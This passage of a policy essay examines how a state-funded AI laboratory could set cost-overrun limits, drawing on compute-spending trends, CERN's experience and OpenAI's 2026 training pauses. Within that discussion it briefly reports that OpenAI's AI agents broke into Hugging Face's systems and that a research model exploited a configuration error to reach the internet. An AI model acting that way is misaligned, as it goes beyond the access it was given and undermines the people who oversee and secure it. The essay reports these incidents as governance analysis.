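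Their long-term plans change quickly too. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend around 600 billion dollars on compute by 2030. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a company presentation from July put the figure at about 856 billion, 43 per cent more. Stan cautioned that the July figure covered infrastructure as well as compute, so part of the gap may come from the different definitions.

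If OpenAI were an intergovernmental project with a 20 per cent overrun threshold, it would have far exceeded that threshold in five months. But the increase may reflect a decision to buy more computing power rather than an overrun. OpenAI expected its annual revenue to rise from 36 billion dollars to 350 billion by 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026).

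The cash OpenAI expected to burn by 2030 fell from about 305 billion dollars in May to 278 billion in July, even as the compute plan grew. Stan explains that partners were financing much of the construction. A joint laboratory whose members supplied data centres in kind would have the same problem as ITER, because its own cash accounts could improve while the members' total bill rose.

### Which costs the limit should cover

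The final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing an AI model. Before it, developers run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but at each company most of the spending went to work other than final runs.

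A cost limit that covered only final training runs would miss most cost growth. OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research compute in 2024, of which about 500 million went to final runs. If the rest had cost 20 per cent more, OpenAI would have spent about another 900 million, even with its final runs on budget.

A council that looked only at final training runs could think costs were falling while the total rose. OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Over roughly the same period, its yearly spending on research compute was on course to rise from about 5 billion dollars to 9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

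A limit on training costs is harder to apply when the same compute also serves users. Anthropic treats compute as a single resource shared by all its work and does not disclose how it decides the split. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that at least two-thirds of the company's 8.95 billion dollars of compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If a joint laboratory also ran its models for member governments, managers could charge an expensive experiment to the service budget. It would be safer to apply the limit to all compute and to include salaries, which CERN left out of the LHC's cost until 2002.

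### Separating planned growth from an overrun

Suppose states approve a flat rate of spending, and actual spending grows by a factor *g* each year. It passes a threshold *h* after *t* years, where

*t* = ln(1 + *h*) / ln(*g*)

With a threshold of 20 per cent (*h* = 0.2), spending passes it after 76 days at the 2.4-fold annual growth estimated in 2024, and after 53 days at the current estimate of 3.5-fold.

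| Growth per year | Basis | Days to pass a 20% threshold | Three-year cost if year one costs 1,000 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | Training costs (Cottier and colleagues) | 76 | 9,160 million |
| 2.8-fold | Largest runs (Cottier and Rahman) | 64 | 11,800 million |
| 3-fold | OpenAI's compute spending (Epoch AI) | 61 | 13,000 million |
| 3.5-fold | Training costs (Epoch AI) | 53 | 16,750 million |
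| 4-fold | Anthropic's compute spending (Epoch AI) | 48 | 21,000 million |

The formula compares rates of spending. The total spent since approval takes longer to exceed the plan by the same percentage, but at 3.5-fold growth it is still 20 per cent too high after about 103 days. Raising the threshold to 100 per cent would not help much either, because the rate of spending would pass it in under seven months.

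So the baseline itself has to grow. If the states plan for growth by a factor *p* and actual spending grows by a factor *a*, the formula becomes

*t* = ln(1 + *h*) / ln(*a* / *p*)

If the plan allows for 2.4-fold annual growth and spending grows threefold a year, spending exceeds the plan by 20 per cent after about 10 months. If the plan allows for 3.5-fold annual growth, spending that grows fourfold a year passes the same threshold after 16 months, and spending that grows fivefold passes it after 6 months.

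This test measures departures from the plan, as an overrun limit should, but its result depends heavily on the chosen growth factor. If governments had founded a laboratory on the 2024 estimate of 2.4-fold annual growth, and costs had then grown at Epoch's current rate of 3.5-fold, the laboratory would have passed the threshold in less than six months. Even 2.9-fold growth, the top of the original confidence interval, would have taken it past the threshold within a year. In either case, the states would need to vote even if the managers had run the laboratory well, because the whole industry had become more expensive.

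### What differs from a collider

An AI laboratory has more natural decision points than ITER because training runs last months, while ITER will take decades to build. Runs are getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year and could last a full year around 2029, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. If that trend holds, the longest runs now take roughly five months.

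Epoch doubts that training runs will last much more than a year. Chips and training methods improve so fast that a developer who starts later can overtake one who started earlier. A council could therefore approve each large run separately, before it begins, without breaking up a project that makes sense only as a whole.

Delay usually makes a collider more expensive, but an AI laboratory that has not yet bought its chips can save money by waiting. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 per cent a year, computing that costs 1,000 million dollars today will cost about 670 million next year and 450 million the year after.

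An index meant to protect a fixed amount of computing would therefore have to lower the approved sum every year. That would be risky, because prices do not fall smoothly. Epoch found that performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as a new generation of chips arrived. Memory's share of chip component costs has also risen, from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent.

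AI hardware can keep some of its value after a project stops, while a half-built collider keeps almost none. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than frontier labs, so a joint laboratory might be able to sell or rent out its hardware. SpaceX's AI unit has agreed to rent up to 120.5 billion dollars of capacity to Anthropic, a competitor, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

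Being able to resell hardware changes when it makes sense to stop. The invented laboratory is worth 1,100 million to its members. If the forecast has risen to 1,500 million and they have committed 600 million, finishing costs another 900 million, which is less than the laboratory is worth, so they should finish. But if they could sell its hardware for 300 million, stopping would save them 1,200 million, and they should stop. An AI laboratory's most likely buyers are its rivals, though, and states that stop a run because they think it is dangerous may not want to help someone else carry out a similar one.

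Long contracts can greatly reduce this flexibility. Anthropic's commitments came to 900.9 billion dollars in November 2026, substantially all for compute and infrastructure, and some run until 2045. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that only 70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027. A body that approved only next year's spending would review less than 8 per cent of the company's commitments.

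Many of these contracts are hard to cancel. Infobae reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even for capacity it does not use, and can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract. It can leave the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice from March. Of the total, then 895.4 billion dollars, 213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, which left about 76 per cent firm. Reuters had earlier reported a similar firm share, about 80 per cent, for a smaller set of commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

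Signing fewer long contracts has its own cost. When demand exceeded its contracted capacity, Anthropic bought 5 billion dollars of short-term compute at much higher prices than under its long contracts. A joint laboratory would have to decide how much extra it was willing to pay to be able to stop.

Rivals will keep spending more on training while the member states decide. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth in AI compute. If a joint laboratory took 21 months to agree on a new plan, as CERN did, and training costs elsewhere kept growing 3.5-fold a year, the leading training runs would cost about nine times as much by the time it agreed. Member states that wanted the laboratory to stay at the frontier would feel strong pressure to approve every cost increase.

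### What OpenAI's pauses show

OpenAI interrupted its most advanced training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause followed a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while smaller runs and tests continued. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.

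According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company held back its largest planned run of this kind for longer, and restarted it on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

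These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop and restart large training runs without losing the project, but weaker evidence about what a council of states could do. OpenAI's managers made the decisions themselves, for security reasons, and did not have to negotiate with ten finance ministries. The pauses also lasted only days or weeks, and the published accounts concern reinforcement learning more than the long first stage of training.

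Pausing costs money, though nobody has published the full cost of these two pauses. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in making the changes, and experts estimated that the compute used to investigate the July hack cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Idle machines could cost much more. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre takes 38 billion dollars to build and 0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. If its owners write off the building cost evenly over five years, a pessimistic assumption because buildings outlast chips, each idle day costs them about 21 million dollars. Two idle weeks would cost 290 million, of which they could recover at most 35 million in running costs by switching everything off. They can also reduce the loss by using the machines for smaller experiments or for customers.

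A laboratory of that size can therefore afford a two-week pause to force a decision, but not a 21-month one. Over 21 months, the owners would write off about 13 billion dollars, and by the end the same money would buy new chips with twice the performance.

The August changes also had a continuing cost. Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent compute overhead. If that figure applied to all of a joint laboratory's compute, the new monitoring alone would use up a 20 per cent overrun threshold.

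Managers close to the limit would then have a reason to do less safety monitoring. States can remove that reason by paying for the monitoring from a separate budget. The states would have to check what managers charged to that budget, since almost any test of a model can be described as safety work.

### A dangerous model can come in under budget

A spending limit does not limit what a model can do. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the newer and more capable model. Better methods can also make an unaffordable training run cheap within a couple of years, so states that rely on cost to detect dangerous training may never learn of it.

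How quickly this happens depends on how fast training methods improve, and estimates of that vary widely. Suppose a run costs 1,000 million dollars today, and chips keep providing 49 per cent more compute per dollar each year. If better methods also cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 1.5 each year, the run will cost about 450 million in a year and 200 million in two. If they cut it by a factor of three, the run will cost about 220 million and then 50 million. At either rate, a limit that rules out the run this year will probably allow it in two years.

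Denain and Wu point out that if most spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from the leading companies could repeat their result for a fraction of the original cost. A joint laboratory could do the same, with a final training run too small to concern its finance committee.

Defenders of cost limits can reply, with some justification, that a threshold still makes managers disclose their plans and ask for a vote. To apply a threshold, the laboratory must forecast its runs, keep honest accounts and let outsiders inspect them. AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so governments would learn far more about their own laboratory than they know about private ones. A very large increase in the scale of training would also usually cost enough to require a council vote.

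But the reply works only when costs rise. If a new method makes a model much more capable and the run finishes 30 per cent under budget, the threshold triggers nothing, and the managers may receive praise for saving money. The states would need a separate rule for that case, such as a vote before any model that passes certain tests can go on to further training. They should not set a very low cost limit instead, because they would vote constantly on routine purchases and still miss a run that finished under budget.

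The two rules could use the same procedure, since a council that can meet within days to consider an overrun can also do so to consider an alarming test result.

### An illustrative rule for three years

The following rule is an illustration and uses round numbers. Ten states contribute equally to a laboratory that expects to spend $1 billion in its first year on compute, experiments and staff. They plan for 3.5-fold growth and approve a three-year spending envelope. Safety monitoring has its own budget.

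The council must vote if the forecast for any year exceeds that year's baseline by 20 per cent or by 1,000 million dollars, whichever is less.

| Year | Baseline, million dollars | 20% of baseline | Fixed limit on growth | A vote is due above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 3,500 | 700 | 1,000 | 4,200 |
| 3 | 12,250 | 2,450 | 1,000 | 13,250 |
| **Total** | **16,750** | – | – | **18,650** |

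The states also approve a reserve of 1,900 million dollars, equal to the gap between the two totals. The finance committee can release 200 million of it in the first year, 700 million in the second and 1,000 million in the third. Anything left at the end of a year goes back to the states.

An independent estimator forecasts the laboratory's costs every quarter. When the forecast exceeds the limit, the council has 30 days to approve a higher figure, and seven of the ten states must agree. If they do not, managers may finish a run already under way as long as it fits within the approved sum and the reserve, but they may not start another large run or sign new contracts for capacity.

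Now suppose costs grow fourfold a year. The second year costs 4,000 million, and the reserve covers the extra 500 million without a vote. The forecast for the third year is 16,000 million, far above the limit. The council can pay for it by charging each state 375 million more than its share of the baseline, or it can approve a smaller run.

The laboratory can also wait until the same run costs less than 13,250 million, which will take just under six months if nearly all the money goes on computing and chips keep improving at the current rate. By then the leading private runs will cost almost twice as much, so the laboratory will have saved money but fallen behind.

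#### Objections to each part

The growing baseline is the most dangerous part because it commits states in principle to 12,250 million dollars in the third year, based on a trend that may not last. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, costs would grow about 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. The laboratory would then need only 9,750 million over three years, and managers would have 7,000 million more than they needed.

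Chip supply is another reason to expect a slowdown. The compute used in the largest training runs is growing fivefold a year, but the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continue, the share of new chips used by the largest runs will double every year, which cannot last long. Epoch nevertheless expects the trends to continue through 2030. The states could recalculate the baseline each year from published data, but they should also keep measuring growth from the original baseline.

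Although two triggers are harder to explain to a parliament than one, they are useful because the fixed sum takes over from the percentage as the laboratory becomes expensive. In the third year, a 20 per cent overrun would cost each state 245 million dollars, so a vote is due at 8 per cent growth. Maiani made the same point about the LHC's overrun. But 8 per cent is a small forecasting error when costs more than triple each year, so the council may face a vote even if the managers forecast well.

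A drawback of the reserve is that managers would probably spend much of it, as people tend to do with money that expires at the end of the year. The council could let them carry unspent money forward, but it would then lose track of how much they could spend before asking. Making the reserve match the limit at least ensures that someone has agreed to pay for the cost growth the limit permits.

The independent estimator may be hard to find. Few people can forecast the cost of a training run, and many of them work, or hope to work, for the laboratory's rivals. The estimator would also need to see contracts and research plans that the laboratory wants to keep secret. Even a well-informed estimator can't know whether an experiment will work. An annual review like CERN's would also be too slow, because planned spending rises by 37 per cent in a quarter.

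The estimator must count contracts when managers sign them, not when the bills arrive. Anthropic links its recent efficiency to capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead. If the joint laboratory bought capacity 12 months ahead, by the end of the first year it would have paid only 6 per cent of the three-year baseline but committed 27 per cent. If it bought 18 months ahead and spending rose steadily within each year, it would have committed 52 per cent. A vote in the second year could then come too late to save much, as the CERN Council's did in 2001, because so much of the money would already be committed.

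Thirty days is a very short time for governments that need their parliaments' consent, and a rushed council may approve whatever the managers propose. But at 3.5-fold growth a year, the planned rate of spending rises by 11 per cent in 30 days and by 23 per cent in 60. Over the 18 months that NASA's rule gives Congress, it would rise more than sixfold. Each parliament could authorise its delegate in advance to approve increases up to a certain sum. Larger increases would have to wait for parliamentary consent, with new runs and contracts on hold.

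The default is a compromise between wasting money and losing control. Stopping every run at once would leave costly machines idle and let four states halt all the laboratory's training to force concessions. Letting a current run finish avoids this, but managers who see a breach coming could start a large run a week early, and the council could not stop it. The states could require a separate vote before any run that costs more than perhaps a tenth of the year's baseline. That would mean more meetings, and in the third year it would apply only to runs above 1,225 million dollars, each of which would cost more than the laboratory's whole first year.
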